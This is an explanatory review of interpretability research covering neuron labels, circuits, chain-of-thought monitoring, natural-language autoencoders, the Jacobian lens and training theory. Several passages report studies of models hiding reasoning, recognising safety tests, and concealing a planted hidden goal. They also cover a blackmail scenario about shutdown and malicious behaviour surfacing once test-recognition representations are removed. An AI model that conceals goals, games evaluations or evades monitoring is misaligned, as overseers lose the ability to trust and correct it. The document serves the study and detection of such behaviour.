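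### Ninety per cent of what?

Neurons in current language models such as Llama and Qwen are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons in the earlier examples. Each one multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Both g (the gate) and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is the neuron's activation and w is a vector that stays the same for every input. If g is 3 and u is 2, a is about 5.7. If u is −2, a is about −5.7, and the neuron adds a vector pointing in the opposite direction. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u.

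A neuron can therefore do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata calls the two sides poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

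Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

The percentage also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron is strongly active on text about the *Titanic* and weakly active on text about other voyages and steam engines of the period. Cammarata would call these topics related, but a stricter judge might count them separately. Software can also make related activity look unrelated. Some of this neuron's activity came just before the word "boat", but the software missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata advises readers to treat the percentage as a rough indication.

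So the jump from 1.7% to 90% reflects newer models, better tools and a different standard, and the two figures alone aren't enough to work out how much each contributed. Readable neurons were also more common in earlier research than the 2023 results imply. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists neurons that detect particular words, neurons that regulate a model's confidence, and small sets that detect whether a number in a sum falls within a certain range.

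Researchers can easily find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because with so many regions to test, some will match by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence until someone has used it to predict something.

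*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that learned features score higher than single neurons on standard evaluations of interpretability. But it also found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so researchers had sometimes trained a second network to find units that the first one already had.

### Do the labels predict anything?

Some of the best evidence for neurons is older than Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". For each neuron v, they estimated

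effect of v ≈ Δv · ∂m/∂v

Here Δv is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, and m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The derivative estimates how much m changes when the neuron's activation changes. The researchers kept the neurons with the largest effects as the circuit, then tested it on new sentences by fixing every other neuron at its average activation:

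faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, a model with everything set to average has no preference, and the circuit alone prefers it by 3.8. The faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit to average and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains all the neurons that matter, the preference should disappear. A circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests.

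That made circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, contrary to what many researchers believed. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which need not mean anything individually. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Much of the difficulty in this case had therefore come from the methods of analysis.

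They also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' test, in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons in Llama represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and the researchers could change the answer by steering those neurons. Neurons have an advantage over an autoencoder's features because they belong to the original model and leave no unexplained error terms. A model also has only one set of neurons, whereas two autoencoders trained on it may produce different dictionaries.

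Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed up Cammarata's essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

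They then looked for each neuron's functions by tracing which earlier parts of the model had activated it and which later parts used its output. They counted occasions with a similar pattern as one mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

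AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- To test whether a description could stand in for a neuron, they removed the neuron and inserted activations guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
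- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, since random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado. The other two are much harder to achieve with a label that merely sounds right. But those two results mostly concern strong activations, and the researchers found that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken.

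Most earlier labels for neurons described only what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which Shone and Dunlap wrote as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons do to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes "John" in the output. An automated description of when it was active didn't mention the name.

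In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against the kind of superposition that would make neurons hardest to read. If two unrelated features shared a neuron, we would expect it to write a little of both whenever it was active, and other neurons to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and in most layers the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had said, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

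The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, a tool that estimates what a vector in the middle of the model represents. It does this by measuring how small changes at that point affect later computation, averaged over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text produces very noisy estimates, which corrupt the average. If the J-lens missed a second concept, that concept would not be counted.

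All these results also depend on which texts the researchers used. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that explanations are most useful in unfamiliar situations, and that a good one should make the model's behaviour easier to predict than it is from the prompt alone. The post suggests testing the methods on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

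This is a fair objection. Shone and Dunlap say researchers gave up on neurons partly because earlier work found that explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset. Safety work depends more on unusual cases than on typical text. For example, the learned features for Haiku described almost nothing about the scrambled request for malware. Neurons would leave no such gap, since they are the model's own parts, but their labels might still be wrong on unusual inputs.

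### Hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. The group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many of its most active neurons they had to keep for each token.

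In all four model families that don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
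| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The group also qualifies the 7.8% figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%.

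Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective for particular words, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. The group then sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

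Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons, while Gemma needs up to 286,000, but the two circuits do different jobs. The 200 neurons only have to account for the choice between two forms of a verb, while the rest of the model keeps running at its average activity. The Gemma neurons have to preserve the model's prediction of every possible next token, with all the other neurons set to zero. The Gemma figure may also be too high, because the group studying that model kept the most active neurons, which are not always the ones that matter most.

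These results make it much less likely that someone could understand a prediction by reading the labels of the neurons involved, and on this measure the task gets harder as models grow. They don't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, because a network could use a huge number of neurons that each have one job. The group plans to test that figure separately.

### Labelled parts and an understood model

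Most of the well-known critics object to the idea that readable neurons bring us close to understanding a whole model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. *Media Monitor* also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda complains that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

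*Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This conflicts less directly with Cammarata's estimate than it seems to, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining how the model works. Hilton's figure is a judgement that depends heavily on what counts as understanding.

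The centre's researchers have a demanding goal, which Winer (2026) describes from a personal perspective in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. They want to detect structure as it forms during training and use it to calculate how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in any test. Developers could then train the model to lower that number. A label such as "Colorado" helps with this only if someone can combine it with thousands of others to calculate what the model will do.

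Combining neuron labels may be difficult even when every label is right. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of steering vectors that each worked well for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. A single vector could also steer for four different tasks, depending on its strength. This matters for neurons because each one adds a vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tests neurons for detecting harmful text and auditing models, describes a neuron as a steering vector that depends on the context. Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, so the experiments show that correct labels can fail to predict a combined effect, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

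MLP neurons are also only part of a transformer. Attention determines which earlier tokens a neuron gets information from, and Arora and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed when they estimated each neuron's effect, as Ameisen and colleagues had done. Even a perfect list of neuron labels would not explain how the model found "Sally" after "Aunt".

The neuron may not be the best unit either. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a basic unit should describe a model's activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements, and offers its own units for Gemma and Llama models.

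Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the essay too far, and says it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter. Each transistor in Jonas and Kording's chip is easy to understand alone, which suggests that combinations could matter a great deal.

So far, the evidence that people can label neurons is fairly good, and the best labels predict strong activations well on the texts researchers have tried. The evidence that labels together provide an explanation covers only narrow tasks, such as verb agreement and state capitals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One priority is to monitor a model's activations directly for signs of bad behaviour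 that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

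## Can a model's internal state be read without tracing its mechanism?

Psychologists can find out what people believe and intend without knowing what their neurons are doing, often just by asking. Several research programmes similarly look for what a language model represents at a given moment, such as a plan, a guess about the user or a suspicion that it is being tested, without tracing which parts of the model computed it. The monitor that Lindsey's team at Anthropic wants could work with that information alone.

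### What models write before they answer

The easiest evidence to get is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. One reason to expect this text to be informative is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces a token. On a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people need paper for a long multiplication. So if a plan takes too many steps to work out without writing, some of the work must appear in the text, where a person or another model might notice the plan.

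The argument gets weaker as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer easy mathematics problems immediately and calculated a time horizon from the results. A horizon of five minutes would mean that a model is right half the time on problems that take a person five minutes. The times are rough, because Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical entrant in AIME, an American school competition, would need.

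Ward, Gould and Woodruff explain in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that if models could complete long tasks without writing out their reasoning, developers could no longer catch dangerous planning by reading the text. Silent reasoning might also drift away from human ways of thinking, since nothing would tie it to the human writing that models learn from.

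Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can mislead. In the cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps hid that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Newer models also have more control over what they write. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking. The company's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception in that model, but anyone who monitors only the text relies on the model not using this control. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's report on the next version, Mythos 5.2, has a section on the same ability.

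### Turning activations into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to reveal what a model does not write in its output. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer describes one activation vector in words, and a reconstructor estimates the vector from that description alone.

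The researchers usually take the vector from the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the model. They insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the snippets, and a last linear step converts its activations into a guess at the original vector. Training minimises

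L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original vector, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer's output is a choice of words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. This makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

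FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect.

The XOR network f shows what this score can and cannot guarantee. On bits, its two neurons have activations of (0, 0) when the bits are equal, (1, 0) when the first bit is larger and (0, 1) when the second is larger. Here are four ways to describe them, assuming that all four pairs of bits are equally common:

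| Description of (0, 0) | Description of (1, 0) | Description of (0, 1) | FVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "equal" | "first larger" | "second larger" | 1 |
| "equal" | "different" | "different" | 0.33 |
| "equal" | "second larger" | "first larger" | 1 |
| "gravy" | "rhubarb" | "custard" | 1 |

The vague description scores badly because the reconstructor's best guess is (0.5, 0.5) whenever the bits differ. Training therefore rewards the verbalizer for informative descriptions. But false descriptions and nonsense also score perfectly as long as the reconstructor learns the same code.

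The descriptions are in readable English because of how training begins. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the initial training, some runs ended in garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

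The verbalizer starts by imitating one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this preparation introduces biases, which they have not studied carefully.

### Fluent and false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by shuffling the snippets in the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the two parts had probably not developed a code in which odd word choices carry the information. However, this test can't detect a code like the swapped labels in the table, because "second larger" keeps its false meaning when translated into French.

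They therefore also checked whether the descriptions made false claims about the text the model was reading. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. In one case it correctly recognised a passage about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

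When the researchers deleted a true claim from a description, the reconstruction worsened more than when they deleted a false one. The difference was too noisy for judging individual claims, but it suggests that falsehoods may persist partly because the verbalizer is penalized little for a wrong detail if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it.

None of this measures how often the verbalizer is wrong about what a model is planning or suspects, because nobody can check such claims against the text. Those claims need support from another method.

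Anthropic found such support when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is strong confirmation, since the faulty data exist whether or not the verbalizer is reliable.

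In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

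They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. In the description for the carrot poem, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. Some of the lines were odd, so the edit did not give the model a fully coherent new plan.

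### Recognising a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't, and in one transcript it never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But the verbalizer's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

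To check whether such descriptions were reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how much reason the model had to suspect a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. An automated grader judged the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The blog monkfrom.earth cites an Anthropic figure of 26% for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

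The researchers also steered the model towards or away from representing its situation as a test, and the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. But they had derived the steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the verbalizer may just have picked up what they had put in.

Rewriting the prompts was a fairer check because it did not edit the activations directly. For example, the researchers turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. In all eleven evaluations, the rewritten prompts produced no more flagged transcripts than the originals, although several of the differences were within the noise.

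These percentages allow comparisons between evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a hundred were a false alarm, and false alarms were independent, sampling 50 descriptions per transcript would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of transcripts.

The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being in a test more often than the verbalizer detected that awareness. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remarks about a test didn't mention one either, so developers still have reason to read the chain of thought.

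### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the autoencoder on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden goal, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied. The model's training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in the programs that rate responses, such as giving higher ratings to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these flaws and to conceal this. AI agents then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned about these flaws, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

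Agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found a description that attributed the chocolate to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

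When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, apparently because they mostly searched that data, and the tool did help them. The tool did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. Success also depended on the layer. A verbalizer trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never mentioned the rating programs.

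The scoring may have favoured the tool slightly. The researchers added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the previous rules undervalued it. They compared the grader with their own judgements of 22 reports before finalising the rules.

It is also not certain where the verbalizer got its information. It started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the invented study. It may have read the concept from the activation, or the activation may have prompted it to recall the study. Either would serve an auditor trying to expose a hidden goal, but only reading the concept from the activation would show that the verbalizer reads activations accurately.

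### The Jacobian lens

A simpler method expresses an activation as a ranked list of words. Its predecessor, the logit lens, takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the multiplication that normally turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer, which often fails in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, which is the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons:

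J(l) = average of ∂h_final / ∂h(l)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l)h))

The derivative is a matrix of how much each number in the final vector, at the same token or a later one, changes when each number in layer l changes slightly. The function norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores, and softmax converts those scores into proportions that add up to one. Suppose that (1, 0) means "cat" and (0, 1) means "dog" in the last layer, and that the layers between a middle layer and the last usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). If the middle layer contains (1, 0), the logit lens gives "cat" and the J-lens gives "dog".

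Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over 1,000 prompts because its value for a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept there. Averaging leaves the model's general disposition to output a word, now or later.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model said "Rugby". The lens was bound to have some connection with what the model said, since they had defined it by its effects on words. They therefore split the model's representation of each concept into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped just this part, the new word reached the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the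 remainder.

The lens also picks up reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" in the middle of the network and "seven" in later layers, though neither word appeared in the output.

The researchers compare these representations with a "global workspace", a small store that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. Many processes can read from it, and it holds whatever a person can report and reason about at that moment. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see "several points of close similarity" with the human version in what the representations do. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes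 that the results don't settle that question.

The comparison also led to the prediction that if a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech, training it to say something should change how it reasons silently. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, which is much better evidence than the words on the list alone.

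The J-lens works differently from the autoencoder, so it provides some independent support for the findings about tests, although both methods come from Anthropic. In safety evaluations, the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. So recognising a test can affect what a model does, which the autoencoder's descriptions could not establish.

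The lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved it in October 2026 by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and computing a separate average for each cluster. They combined these averages using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new version, called the J++ lens, was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It is still a single matrix for each layer, so it is just as easy to apply.

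The two approaches also differ in how much compute they need. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run on a whole transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on LessWrong, found that monitoring with the lens takes almost no extra compute if it checks for only a small set of words.

### Contents without steps

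In Marr's terms, these methods reveal part of the algorithmic level, the representations, but not the steps that connect them. For the two XOR networks, an accurate verbalizer would report which input bit is larger in the case of f and how many input bits are 1 in the case of g. These reports would show that the networks work differently, but not that g subtracts twice its second neuron's activation, so nobody could work out from them that g gives −2 for the inputs 3 and 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that their method gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements.

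Knowing what a model's internal state represents is enough for some purposes. The model replied in Russian because it represented the user as a Russian speaker. That explanation suggests where to look for the underlying cause, and the developers could find the faulty data without identifying any neurons. But the explanation doesn't show which other prompts would cause the same mistake.

A model may also have information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

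Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in ordinary grammar. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story told in the past tense, it used the right tense without the word "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked the model when the events took place. When they suppress the representations that the lens detects, the model still writes fluently but does poorly at more complex reasoning. So the lens would probably detect a deception that the model has to work out step by step, but it might miss one that training had made as automatic as grammar.

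## Can a theory of training explain the trained model?

Attribution graphs, neuron labels and the J-lens are used to study a finished model, while Simon and colleagues start from the training that produced it. They want learning mechanics, a theory of training, to become the physics of neural networks, alongside the biology that mechanistic interpretability provides. Jamie Simon, who also works at the AI company Imbue, told the company that interpretability is still mostly a qualitative science. Learning mechanics would consist of equations for how a network's weights, representations and performance change during training. Most of these equations would describe averages over many weights or examples.

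A theory like this might explain why training produced one XOR network and not the other, which nobody can learn by examining the finished networks. Simon and colleagues see five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging: simplified networks that people can solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviours that very different networks share.

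### Small networks and infinite ones

A deep linear network has several layers but no function like ReLU between them. It can only compute a linear function of its input, but its weights multiply each other, so they don't change in a simple way during training. The smallest example outputs a·b·x and has to learn to output s·x. Write u for the product ab. If a and b start out equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, then (with a suitable choice of units)

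du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product u grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value after 1.0 units of time when s is 4, and after 3.5 units when s is 1. Under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, larger networks of this kind split into many such equations, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. They learn the strongest patterns first, and they learn each one suddenly after a long period of little progress, without any change in the training. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs.

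Theorists study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules and then apply it to real containers. They find two kinds of training, called lazy and rich, depending on how they scale the weights. In lazy training, each weight hardly changes, but there are so many that the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In rich training, the weights change a lot and neurons specialise.

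The same contrast appears in a finite network. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a large number, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by a small number, its neurons turned towards the directions of the three. A lazy network can fit its data without developing new features, so interpretability researchers who looked for learned features inside it would find little.

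Theories of training settings, or hyperparameters, have been the most useful to engineers, who otherwise find good settings by trial and error. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs of size 1, and one training step changes each of its weights by η in the same direction. The sum then changes by nη, so a learning rate that suits 100 inputs produces changes 100 times too large when there are 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by n corrects this. The Maximal Update Parameterization extends this reasoning by adjusting several settings together as a network gets wider. When researchers trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard parameterization but stayed nearly constant under this one. Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. However, the theory assumes infinite width and does not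 fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths.

Some evidence for shared behaviour comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Models with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same noise. Vision models and language models also represent the world in more similar ways as they improve, although Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this result depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity. If universality holds, a theory tested on one model should apply to others, but the two XOR networks show that systems can give the same outputs while working differently.

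### The edge of stability

One of the empirical laws concerns the shape of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along a single direction looks roughly like ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means that λ has to be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200:

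| Curvature λ | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | First three steps from w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 150 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 200 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 250 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. According to standard theory, training should be stable only while the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness in small networks trained on every example at every step. It rose to about 2/η and then stayed there or just above. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, it settled near 200. When it first crossed the limit, the weights began to swing back and forth ever more widely, as in the last row of the table, and about 215 steps later the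 loss jumped. But training recovered, and over longer periods the loss continued to fall.

Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through another run to show that the rate had been limiting the sharpness. The cut raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. With infinitely small steps there is no limit, and the sharpness of one image network trained this way rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

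Training recovers because the curvature λ depends on the weights, so gradient descent can change it. The derivative of ½λw² with respect to λ is ½w², so wider swings push the curvature down harder. Once the curvature is below the limit, the swings die away and it can rise again. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this idea into equations that average out the swings and accurately predict the long-term path of the weights. Solving the equations is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. They become less accurate at high learning rates and may fail for networks with ReLU.

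Developers train language models on random batches of text, with more complicated update rules than plain gradient descent. Because the batches differ, the sharpness alone doesn't determine the limit. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. They approximated the loss around each checkpoint by a quadratic formula, simulated training on it at several learning rates, and found the rate at which the weights began to grow without bound. The actual learning rate was often close to this threshold, but not when the batches were small or after a large enough cut in the learning rate, which developers usually make late in training.

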